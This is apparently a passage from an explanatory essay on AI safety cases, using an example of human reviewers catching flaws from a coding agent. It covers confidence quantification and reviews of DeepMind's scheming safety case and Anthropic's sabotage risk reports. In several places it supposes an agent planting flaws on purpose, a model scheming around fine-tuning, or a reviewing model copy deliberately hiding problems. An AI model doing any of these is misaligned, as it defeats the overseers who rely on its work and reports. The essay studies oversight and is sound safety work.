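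Bloomfield and Rushby observe that a counter-case needs only one strong defeater, whereas a safety case has to deal with all of them. This makes counter-cases an efficient way to find gaps, but a list of plausible weaknesses doesn't show how often oversight fails. The reviewers had no data on how often it fails and didn't claim that Gemini would cause severe harm. They recommended that DeepMind test its own reviewers and monitors under realistic adversarial conditions and provide evidence that the layers of oversight are independent.

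DeepMind had limited involvement in the review. Mary Phuong, the safety case's first author, clarified the intended top-level claim before the review began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately made the claim broad because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the argument depends even more on the oversight premise.

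The lack of evidence about oversight matters whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it only as research, because DeepMind used the oversight premise to decide how much stealth would be dangerous. The reviewers couldn't tell which it had done, so they applied the stricter standard for deployment, though they also said that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. One could object that this standard was too demanding, since a research paper can reasonably leave out a full hazard log.

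### Eliminating the reasons for failure

A safety case can also be built entirely from defeaters. In eliminative argumentation, engineers start with the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason why that might be true. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by ruling out the ways it could be false. Engineers have used this approach for real systems, including the one that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. Bloomfield and colleagues generally prefer positive arguments but think that negative ones can help counter confirmation bias.

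For the code reviewers, the starting point would be the doubt that reviewers accept more than 20% of serious flaws. A reviewer who accepts a seriously flawed change either didn't read the relevant code, read it without noticing the flaw, noticed the flaw but thought it minor, or recognised it as serious and approved the change anyway. This list is complete because it follows the review from start to finish.

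However, ruling out each reason separately isn't enough when the claim is about a rate. Suppose each of the four failures causes the judge to miss 6% of serious flaws. Each is well below the 20% limit, but together they bring the miss rate to 24%. The company has to divide the 20% among the four failures, perhaps allowing 5% for each, and show that each stays within its share.

### Keeping a record of each doubt

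A defeater is hard to reassess if nobody remembers who raised it or why the company dismissed it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording this. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good documentation and organised the form around six questions. A simplified card for the doubt about long changes might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
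|---|---|
| What? | Reviewers approve long changes without reading them. This attacks the premise that they accept at most 20% of serious flaws. |
| Why? | The trial used short changes and assumed that length makes no difference. |
| Who? | A safety engineer and an experienced code reviewer raised the doubt. |
| When? | It applies when the queue is long. Check again after each update to the agent. |
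| Where? | Changes of over 1,000 lines |
| How? | The agent now splits long changes. A flaw spread across several parts may still get through. |

Gohar and colleagues give the example of a drone that combines several kinds of sensor to detect nearby aircraft. The safety case assumed that the sensors would make up for one another's errors, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify errors they share. A company makes a similar mistake if it counts on a second reviewer who overlooks the same flaws as the first.

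Gohar and colleagues found that some published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." The form prompts people to explain what could go wrong and what would follow, and it helps new staff who missed the original discussion. The researchers have tried it on only two main case studies so far and leave user studies to future work. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company records many trivial doubts and omits the serious ones, so a large number of completed cards is weak evidence of a thorough search.

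Safety experts disagree about whether the people who assess a finished case should take these records into account. A co-worker of Bloomfield and colleagues says an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". But an assessor may want to know whether the developers considered a particular worry and how they resolved it. Bloomfield and colleagues' software can show or hide the defeaters to suit either view.

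### Reviewers of safety cases make mistakes too

The people who search for defeaters have the same weaknesses as the judge they are investigating. A developer who wants a system to pass may not look very hard for reasons to reject it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* therefore recommends that the team challenge its own argument first, followed by colleagues outside the team and then people outside the company. The team can hold a "pre-mortem", in which everyone imagines that the safety case has failed and asks what the most likely reason was.

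The paper compares this process to a trial, in which the defence and prosecution have opposite biases that partly cancel out. It also mentions an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. Someone involved in challenging that safety case partly credited the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming the system was safe.

But opposite biases don't correct a belief that both sides share. If the developers and their challengers all assume that experienced engineers can spot timing bugs, nobody will question that assumption. Somebody also has to decide whether the developers' answer refutes a defeater. That person can dismiss a real problem, like a reviewer's miss, or uphold a spurious one, like a false alarm.

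Experts can disagree even about whether a defeater is well stated. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyses the scores that two safety experts gave to 171 AI-written defeaters for a car's adaptive cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. The experts scored how well each defeater described what was wrong, where the problem was and why it mattered. When scoring the description of why it mattered, they agreed on 42 of 75 cruise-control defeaters, or 56%. They would have agreed on about 57% by chance, because both gave most defeaters the top score. Agreement was better on the other questions but never more than moderate. The scores measure the quality of the description, not whether the defeater is true, so they don't show how often the experts would dismiss a real problem.

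Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to score defeaters automatically. It agreed with each expert more closely than the experts agreed with each other. But it learned from defeaters that both experts had scored the same, so it may copy any bias the experts share.

Language models can also search for defeaters, which could help reviewers with long safety cases. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues note in *LLMs as Judges* (2025) that a safety case for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who struggle to find the argument in so much material may end up checking mainly the presentation. Yu and colleagues had four models review assurance cases and found that most did so fairly well. But the reviews sometimes contained fabrications or comments too generic to be useful, so people still had to refine them.

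Those models, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may make far fewer such mistakes. Even so, if a model generates hundreds of defeaters, someone has to sort them, and a tired person may discard the important one. If the model doing the search is a copy of the agent under review, it may also share the agent's blind spots or deliberately leave out a serious problem.

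DeepMind's outside reviewers recommend that reviewers assess the risks and weak points themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that it doesn't influence them. They also recommend that reviewers work alone before discussing the case as a group.

### Doubts that nobody has raised

No one can show that a search has found every defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who has installed a new light. The bulb, switch and wiring all work, so the argument that the light is OK seems complete until someone asks whether it will still work in a few months.

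A company could roughly estimate how many defeaters it has missed by having two teams search separately, much as it can estimate the number of flaws in its code. Suppose one team finds 12 defeaters, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10/8 = 15. The teams have found 14 between them, which suggests that one is missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same defeaters, and it leaves out any that neither team could have thought of.

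Reviewers can also lose track of doubts they have already raised. At the end of their project, DeepMind's reviewers went back to their first notes and found several significant points they hadn't developed during six weeks of structured review. One was that DeepMind's safety case seemed to mix the argument that the model is unable to cause harm with the argument that human oversight would stop it.

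When a team can't show that its safety case lists every doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an entry for "other doubts" to the diagram. The entry has no evidence beneath it, so the gap stays visible and the team can't call the case finished until someone has dealt with it. For the code reviewers, the entry might be "Reviewers have a blind spot that nobody has thought to test."

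## Putting a number on confidence in the argument

Even after the company has dealt with every doubt it knows about, it can't be certain that its premise about the reviewers is true. In the trial with planted flaws, the reviewers missed 100 of 500, so the trial couldn't settle whether their true miss rate is at most 20%. Suppose the company relaxes the premise to "Reviewers accept at most 25% of seriously flawed changes" and is 95% confident that this is true. The 25% limits how often reviewers accept seriously flawed changes, while the 95% is the company's confidence that this limit holds.

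### The judge's error rate and confidence in it

The 25% is a ceiling on the share of seriously flawed changes that the reviewers accept, and the 95% is how confident the company is in that ceiling, given its evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares this kind of confidence to a weather forecaster's record. If a forecaster's predictions of sun have come true 19 times in 20, people can be 95% confident in the next one.

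"95% confident that the miss rate is at most 25%" is very different from "the judge is right 95% of the time". Under the first claim, the judge could still miss up to one serious flaw in four. The second sets no limit on misses, because a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time when only 0.1% of what they review is seriously flawed.

The two probabilities also behave differently over time. With a miss rate of 25%, the share of flaws the reviewers miss settles near 25% over many flaws. The 5% doubt about the premise doesn't average out like this. If the premise is false and the true miss rate is 60%, it stays at 60% every month. *Assurance 2.0* illustrates the difference with a coin. The number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is uncertain because of chance (aleatory uncertainty). Someone who doesn't know whether the coin is fair is also uncertain from lack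 of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call a probability inside a claim "internal" and confidence in the claim "external". A fallible judge's error rate has to be internal. Suppose the company had kept its original premise, "The reviewer rejects every seriously flawed change", and assigned it 80% confidence because reviewers catch 80% of flaws. This premise is known to be false, so confidence in it should be close to zero.

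Once the claim includes the error rate, the company can accept a weaker claim in return for more confidence. If the trial was a fair test, its result supports a ceiling on the miss rate of 20% with about 50% confidence, 23% with 95% and 25% with more than 99%. This treats statistical confidence as degree of belief, which is reasonable if people knew little about the miss rate beforehand. But the planted flaws may have been easier to spot than real ones, so the company lowers its confidence in the 25% ceiling to 95%. Somebody has to judge the size of that reduction, because no formula gives it.

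### Carrying confidence up the argument

The judge premise is only one of the claims that the company's safety case needs. Suppose the company has this much confidence in each:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers accept at most 25% of seriously flawed changes. | 95% |
| The agent submits an average of at most 10 such changes a month. | 90% |
| An average of 2.5 serious flaws a month causes no unacceptable harm. | 90% |
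| The agent has no other way to alter the product. | 98% |

The top-level claim follows if all four are true. If they are independent, the chance of that is the product of the four confidences, about 75%.

The company can also add up the doubts, which are 5%, 10%, 10% and 2%. They total 27%, so its confidence in the top-level claim should be at least 73%. The chance that at least one claim is false is highest when no two are ever false together, and it is then 27%. The bound therefore holds without independence, although *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* lists independence as an assumption of both methods.

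Dependence between the four claims can help, because the argument needs all of them to be true, and for a given amount of doubt in each, that is more likely if they tend to be false together. Dependence is harmful when two people review the same change, since the company needs only one of them to catch the flaw. The first two claims probably do tend to be false together, because the company used the miss rate to estimate how many flaws the agent submits. If the doubts about all four claims overlapped as much as possible, confidence that all four are true would be 90%, the same as for the weakest of them.

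*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies both methods to a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim is that an AI company would detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. Its three subclaims are that the company would detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within the next five and shut the model down within one more. Each subclaim has its own evidence and a side-claim, and one more side-claim connects the three, for seven components in total. With invented confidences, including 60% in the evidence about detection, the product method puts confidence in the seven-day claim at about 20%, and the sum of doubts puts it at zero.

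To reach 95% overall, the company would need about 99.3% confidence (p) in each of the seven components. Under the product method, p<sup>7</sup> = 0.95, so p is 99.27%. Under the sum of doubts, 7(1 − p) = 0.05, so p is 99.29%. A complete safety case has many more components, and with 100 of them, p would have to be 99.95%. It is hard to see how anyone could be so sure that executives would take a profitable model offline within a day.

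Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed both methods for safety cases, but they no longer recommend them for general use. Confidence falls with every uncertain claim that a company writes down, so a careful safety case can score worse than one that leaves its assumptions out. The methods also ignore why an argument has several subclaims. The new approach is to choose the calculation that fits the reason. This table, adapted from their report, starts with three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

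| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how they are related. | Add the doubts. | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent. | Multiply the confidences. | 61% |
| All are needed, and each depends on the ones before. | Multiply 90% by the later claims' confidence given the earlier ones (89% and 95%). | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk (50%, 30% and 20% of it). | Take the weighted average. | 86.5% |
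| Each is enough alone, but the weaker ones add nothing to the strongest. | Take the highest. | 90% |
| Each is enough alone, and they fail independently. | Multiply the doubts. | 99.7% |

The seven-day claim belongs in the third row because shutting the model down in time only helps if the company has already detected the attack. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the original confidences were already conditional in this way, so multiplying them was correct, and the result was low because the confidences themselves were low.

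The choice of row matters a great deal, and the weighted average is the easiest to misuse. It works when only one of several situations can occur. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the agent will work on the company's website next month and a 40% chance that it will work on payments. If the company is 95% confident in its premise for the website and 80% for payments, its overall confidence is 89%. But the four claims in the code-review argument all have to be true. Their average is 93%, while confidence that all four are true can be at most 90%, even if their doubts overlap completely.

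### A panel of language models

Before any of these calculations can start, somebody must supply confidences for the claims at the bottom of the argument. One way to get them is a Delphi panel, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a panel of 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, each playing one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped when its estimates were close together, or after five rounds. The final figure gave more weight to members whose answers had changed least.

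The researchers tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes. It was better calibrated than the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The researchers then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack safety case would be sustained. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the estimates for each defeater typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points.

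This makes the estimates reproducible, which human panels often struggle to achieve, but it doesn't make them accurate. The 50 experts were one model under different instructions, so they could share a mistake and repeat it in every run. Giving more weight to panel members whose estimates don't change rewards stubbornness as well as knowledge. The forecasting test also used questions that eventually had public answers, whereas nobody may ever find out whether an agent's explanations persuade reviewers to accept flaws. The researchers suggest mixing human experts with the models, which would help most where the humans know something about the particular company. Newer models may also forecast better.

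### From confidence to the chance of a miss

A decision-maker may want a single number for the chance that reviewers will accept the next seriously flawed change. That number can't simply be 25%, because the company isn't certain that 25% is the ceiling.

British regulators faced a similar problem in the early 1990s with the software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in that figure, and the regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because a simpler backup system could make up the difference. At one stage, people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability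 of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out when such reasoning is justified.

Suppose all that the company can say is that it has confidence 1 − x that the miss rate is at most y. The chance of missing the next flaw is the average of all the possible miss rates, weighted by how likely the company thinks each one is. To find the highest value this average could have, assume the worst on both sides of the ceiling:

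- With probability 1 − x, the premise is true, and the miss rate is as high as it allows, which is y.
- With probability x, the premise is false, and the reviewers miss everything.

The chance of a miss is then at most (1 − x)y + x, or x + y − xy. With x at 5% and y at 25%, this upper bound is 28.75%.

The formula also shows why the company was right to relax its premise. The trial supported a 20% ceiling with only about 50% confidence, which gives a bound of 60%. A higher ceiling held with more confidence gives a much lower bound.

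The doubt x sets a floor under the bound:

| Ceiling on the miss rate (y) | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence | Bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28.75% | 25.75% | 25.1% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 5.95% | 1.99% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 0% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |

A better judge lowers y but not x. In this example, x is mostly the chance that the trial misled the company because the planted flaws were unlike real ones. If they were, testing better reviewers on the same planted flaws would still set no limit on how many real flaws they miss. Only better evidence about the judge can lower x. Bishop and colleagues calculate that to treat 1 in 1,000 as the true failure rate, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. They consider the bound too conservative to be useful on its own.

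One way to improve it is to justify a less extreme worst case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a "chain of confidence" calculation, in which the overall risk is

R = P<sub>ok</sub> × R<sub>ok</sub> + (1 − P<sub>ok</sub>) × R<sub>¬ok</sub>

Here P<sub>ok</sub> is the confidence that the argument is correct, R<sub>ok</sub> is the risk if it is, and R<sub>¬ok</sub> is the risk if it isn't. Setting R<sub>¬ok</sub> to 100% gives Bishop and colleagues' bound. If the company could show that reviewers would catch at least 40% of serious flaws even if the main premise were false, the bound would fall from 28.75% to 26.75%. But the company couldn't use the same trial to show this, because the doubt is about that trial.

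Experience can also lower the bound. The worst case includes a 5% chance that reviewers miss everything, which a single catch rules out. By Bishop and colleagues' method, the bound falls to 26.0% if reviewers catch the next flaw and to 25.3% if they catch the next five. It never falls below 25%, however long the run continues, because the company hasn't specified how the miss rate might be distributed below its ceiling. For software, an expert can get past this limit by assigning some probability to the program having no faults, but nobody can plausibly do that for a human judge.

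This improvement requires representative cases and a reliable way to recognise every failure. Ordinary code review doesn't reliably reveal every failure, because missed flaws stay hidden, and planted flaws may not be representative.

The bound also applies only to the next flaw, and multiplying it by itself to cover several flaws can be dangerously optimistic. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the reviewers miss three flaws. Cubing 28.75% gives a 2.4% chance that they miss all three. But in the worst case, there is a 5% chance that the premise is false and the reviewers miss every flaw. Even if each miss is independent once the miss rate is fixed, the worst-case chance of missing all three is 95% × (25%)<sup>3</sup> + 5%, or about 6.5%.

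### When a second argument helps

Confidence that all the required claims are true can't rise when another claim is added, but it can rise when one of the existing claims gets a second supporting argument. Engineers call an argument with two or more independent lines of support "multi-legged".

Suppose a tester searches a large sample of accepted changes, and this search alone would make the company 90% confident that reviewers miss at most 25% of serious flaws. The trial with planted flaws had already made it 95% confident of this. If either argument is enough to establish the premise, and they fail independently, both fail with probability 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so the company can be 99.5% confident.

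Bloomfield and Rushby use the same figures for software that engineers check by testing it and by analysing its code without running it. Multiplying the doubts is accurate only if the arguments fail independently. If the second fails whenever the first does, confidence stays at 95%. Partial dependence is more realistic. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the company has defined "serious flaw" badly, which would ruin both the trial and the search, and that the two arguments' other weaknesses are independent. Confidence in the premise is then about 96.9%. A third argument that used the same definition could not raise it above 97%.

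The arguments also have to be informative. If the company starts with no idea whether the premise is true, two worthless studies would each leave its confidence at 50%. Multiplying the doubts would then produce 75% confidence, even though neither study provided any evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby reduce this danger by first asking whether each piece of evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite.

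Bloomfield and Rushby make an odd adjustment for doubt about independence, though. If confidence that the two arguments are diverse enough is only 90%, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% that the first argument provides alone. A second argument that overlapped with the first wouldn't help, but it wouldn't make the first one worse. If confidence is 99.5% when the arguments are independent and 95% when they overlap completely, weighting these by 90% and 10% gives about 99%.

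### Bayesian networks, belief functions and counts

A Bayesian network is useful when claims depend on one another in complicated ways. Each node in the network is something uncertain, arrows show which nodes affect which, and a table gives each node's probabilities for every state of the nodes that point to it. Suppose the company is 90% confident that its trial was representative. If it was, the premise about the reviewers has a 98% chance of being true and the claim about the number of flaws 95%. If it wasn't, each has only a 40% chance. Assume also that the two claims are independent once it is known whether the trial was representative. The chance that both are true is then

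90% × 98% × 95% + 10% × 40% × 40% = 85.4%

Multiplying the two claims' overall probabilities ignores their common cause and would give 82.5%. The company can also use the network to see how finding out whether the trial was representative would change its confidence. Confidence in both claims would rise to 93.1% if the trial was representative and fall to 16% if it wasn't, so the question is well worth investigating. The drawback is that someone has to supply all these probabilities. Software can't build the network from a safety case diagram alone, because the diagram doesn't show the dependencies.

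Dempster–Shafer theory separates disbelief from ignorance. An expert judging a premise can divide 100% among "true", "false" and "either". Suppose the expert assigns 70% to true, 10% to false and 20% to either. The premise then has a "belief" of 70% and a "plausibility" of 90%, which is the sum of the shares for true and either. An ordinary probability of 70% wouldn't show that most of the remaining 30% is ignorance, which more evidence might remove.

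The difficulty is in combining opinions. Dempster's rule multiplies the experts' figures, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest to 100%. Suppose two experts are asked for the main cause of the reviewers' misses. One assigns 99% to fatigue and 1% to bad tools, and the other assigns 99% to poor training and 1% to bad tools. Bad tools is the only answer they both allow, so the rule gives it 100%, although both experts thought it very unlikely. Researchers have proposed many replacement rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory. They also think the theory is unsuitable for use inside a safety case, where the steps are meant to be logical.

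A third approach, called Baconian after Francis Bacon, avoids probabilities and counts how many of the known defeaters people have resolved. If the company has resolved six of the eight doubts about its code reviewers, its confidence is "six out of eight". The two open doubts could be trivial or fatal, so this doesn't mean the premise has a 75% chance of being true. If someone finds two more doubts, the count falls to six out of ten, even though the company now understands its reviewers better. The count is also open to defeater hacking, since resolving trivial doubts raises it. It works better as a progress report than as a measure of how likely the premise is to be true.

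### What critics and defenders make of the numbers

The most thorough criticism of such methods is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016). They examined twelve proposals: five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related approach, and one used weighted averages. They made small changes to the proposals' own examples and found implausible results for nine of the twelve. For the other three, they had no suitable worked example to start from. Later papers sometimes report, incorrectly, that all twelve failed.

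In one example, a system is safe if its engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list. The original calculation assumed 85% confidence that the list was complete and gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. In other methods, one very weak claim can have little effect on the result when there are many strong ones. If 19 claims have 99% confidence and one has 10%, their average is still almost 95%.

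Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the methods work, and found very little. In an experiment with 31 master's students, one method's results differed from the students' own assessments by about as much as those assessments varied when students repeated a task. But the experimenters had used the same students to set the method's parameters. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but the survey didn't test whether it did. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to release a critical system.

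Practitioners seem to share these doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce the evidence in a safety case to single numbers. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

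Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples arise because the methods use one calculation to assess both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In their approach, people calculate confidence only after checking the logic and resolving the defeaters. They would reject the argument with the 0.01% hazard list before doing any arithmetic. For the version with 85% confidence in the list, their formula gives 76.5% confidence in safety, which reflects the weakness of the list much better.

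This addresses the counterexamples, but nobody has yet shown that safety cases to which the new method assigns 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time. Showing this would be hard for claims about rare disasters, even with a large study, because most false claims would never be exposed.

The defenders have a stronger case when they use the numbers to compare arguments and find weak points. Words can mislead too, and Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which people interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently. They also acknowledge the opposite failure in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on risk figures that left out their engineers' concerns.

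In the code-review argument, the product of the four confidences was 75%. Raising confidence in the judge premise from 95% to 99% would increase the product to 79%, while raising confidence in the claim about the agent's flaws from 90% to 99% would increase it to 83%. If the two cost about the same, the company might therefore do better to count the agent's flaws more carefully than to run another trial of its reviewers. That advice would hold if all the confidences were a few points too high, but not if the company had badly overestimated its confidence in the judge premise. It can check this by repeating the calculation with that premise at 80%. Raising the premise to 99% would then increase the product more than the work on the agent's flaws would.

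## What can be claimed about the risk that remains

The company in the code-review example could be about 75% confident that flaws from its agent cause no unacceptable harm. More work might raise that figure, but never to 100%. Somebody eventually has to decide whether to run the agent despite the remaining doubts, and the safety case has to describe those doubts well enough for that person to decide.

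### Residual doubts

A residual doubt is one that remains after investigation. It may come from weak evidence or from the argument, for instance from a step that makes a claim likely without guaranteeing it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends telling decision-makers the main doubts as well as how much confidence is left. Two safety cases with 75% confidence can call for different decisions. The company can hire more reviewers if most of the doubt is about whether they have enough time, but hiring won't resolve a doubt about whether the agent plants flaws on purpose.

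Assurance 2.0 sorts residual doubts by the risk they carry. The company has to remove or reduce significant doubts. It may accept minor ones, but only if it does so deliberately and records its reasons. It also has to consider the minor doubts together, since ten doubts that each have a 1% chance of making the judge premise false could lower confidence in that premise by 10 percentage points.

| Residual doubt | Example in code review | Response |
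|---|---|---|
| Significant | A missed flaw could leak customer data, which nobody can undo. | Bar the agent from that code. |
| Minor | Reviewers are slightly less accurate late in a shift. | Accept it and record why. |
| Minor but numerous | Several small effects each raise the miss rate a little. | Estimate their total before accepting any of them. |
| Unidentified | Reviewers have a blind spot that nobody has thought to test. | Prepare to notice harm early and recover from it. |

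The last row is the hardest because risk combines how severe a harm is with how often it happens, and the company knows neither for an unidentified hazard. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that many of the worst accidents happen when parts that each work correctly interact in a way nobody expected. Engineers often overlook these interactions because they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. For example, a company that studies only its agent and its reviewers might forget that some customers install every new version automatically, within minutes.

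Nobody knows the size of such a doubt, but a company that accepts it can still prepare to recover from failures, for example by keeping old versions of the product ready to restore. Bloomfield and Rushby call this resilience and think it suits new technologies where some failures are acceptable. They don't think it applies directly to irreversible harms, though they suggest using similar techniques to detect near misses. In code review, a near miss could be a serious flaw that a reviewer accepted but an unrelated test caught.

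The person who accepts a doubt is also rarely the one who would suffer if it proved justified. Customers aren't present when a software company decides how many flaws to accept. In the nuclear industry a regulator partly represents the public, but an AI company that assesses its own safety case has to bring in someone from outside to do that.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Meeting a numerical target would not be enough under British safety law. A company that accepted two serious flaws a month, or 24 a year, would meet a target of no more than 30 a year, but it would still have to do more to reduce the risk.

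The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of a mine road collapsed. An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

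Britain's workplace safety regulator generally treats a worker's annual risk of death as intolerable above about 1 in 1,000 and as broadly acceptable below about 1 in a million. Between those figures, the employer may run the risk only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so an employer who meets the upper limit must still look for further precautions.

Suppose the software company applied the same test. Hiding the agent's explanation until the reviewer has given a first verdict would cost almost nothing, so the company should do it even though it already meets its target. If testers checked all 10,000 changes a month, at 20 minutes each, the company would need about 21 more full-time staff, which it might reasonably call disproportionate. But one tester could check the 500 changes a month that affect logins and payments. If half of the serious flaws are in those changes, and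 the tester complements the reviewer as well as the tester in the earlier example did, accepted flaws would fall from 24 a year to about 13.

The Coal Board lost its case over a similar point. It argued that shoring up every road in its mines would cost too much, but the court replied that not every road needed shoring up.

Deciding what is reasonable is easier in an industry with established good practice. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites car electronics and aircraft software, where standards specify how rigorous safety work must be at each level of risk. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves when they have done enough, often while competitors are waiting to release their own models.

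### The strongest honest claim for the code reviewers

With its present evidence, and assuming that it has barred the agent from code that handles customer data, the company could write:

> From 1 January to 31 March, version 4 of the agent may submit up to 10,000 changes a month to this product, except to code that handles customer data. Reviewers who know the codebase will have the test results and at least 20 minutes for each change. The company expects them to accept about 6 seriously flawed changes over the three months. It is at least 85% confident that the underlying average is no more than 2.5 a month, or 7.5 over the period. If that is right, and flaws arise and pass review independently of one another, there is a 96% chance that reviewers will accept no more than 12. These figures assume that real flaws resemble the 500 planted ones. The head of engineering, who can stop the agent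 at any time, accepts the remaining risk.

The company is 95% confident that reviewers miss at most 25% of serious flaws, and 90% confident that the agent submits an average of at most 10 such flaws a month. Subtracting the remaining doubts of 5% and 10% from 100% leaves at least 85% confidence that both limits hold, whether or not the doubts are related.

The limit of 12 is less robust because it does assume that missed flaws are independent. If one misunderstanding leads the agent to write the same flaw into several changes, and reviewers miss it every time, a bad quarter becomes more likely even though the average stays the same. With an average of 7.5, the chance of 13 or more could then be as high as 58%. A company that can't rule out such clusters should drop the 96% figure and keep only the claim about the average.

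The statement also covers only the number of flaws, not the harm they do. To claim that the flaws cause no unacceptable harm, the company also needs its other two claims: that it can find and undo the damage, and that the agent has no other way to alter the product. Its minimum confidence then falls to 73%. The head of engineering may reasonably decide that this is too low and restrict the agent further.

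### Claims that go beyond the evidence

A safety case can't state that human oversight prevents harm from the agent, because reviewers in the trial accepted 100 of 500 planted flaws. A year without an accident wouldn't establish the claim either, because the agent may not have written anything dangerous that year. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had a problem with a similar premise about ordinary oversight.

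The company might also want to claim that reviewers would catch a rare catastrophic flaw. If 1% of serious flaws are catastrophic and the trial contained them in that proportion, it would have included five. Even if reviewers caught all five, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate for catastrophic flaws would be 45%. Missing all five would raise their overall miss rate by only one percentage point. The company would need a separate trial with many catastrophic flaws, but it can only plant the kinds it has thought of.

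The trial also does not show that the miss rate will hold for a more capable agent. Suppose a new version writes half as many serious flaws but makes them subtler, so that reviewers miss 60% of them. The reviewers would then accept three serious flaws a month instead of two, making the product less safe even though the agent had improved by the usual measure.

### How AI developers describe the remaining risk

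Anthropic has published the most detailed claims of this kind. In its Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, quotes the report's conclusion that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic rated the risk very low but not negligible. Its evidence cutoff was 20 August 2025, about two months before it finished the report, and it explained that no decision under its safety policy depended on the report yet.

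Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating, "Very low but not negligible". It listed internal monitoring, security controls and alignment audits as the current mitigations. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

These ratings rightly allow for some risk. But a phrase such as "very low" is hard to test, because a year without a catastrophe would be consistent with a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. A numerical estimate could seem more precise than it is, because there are no past catastrophes to base it on. A developer can still give numbers for what it can measure, such as how many planted acts of sabotage its reviewers miss.

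Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument about misalignment into eight claims, worded with varying degrees of confidence. The company considers the expected harm from known misalignment low. If a model had severe, undetected misalignment that affected all its behaviour, Anthropic thinks catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Another claim is that its threat modelling is sufficient, and doubts about unidentified hazards bear on that claim. The listed limitations include the possibility that dangerous capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

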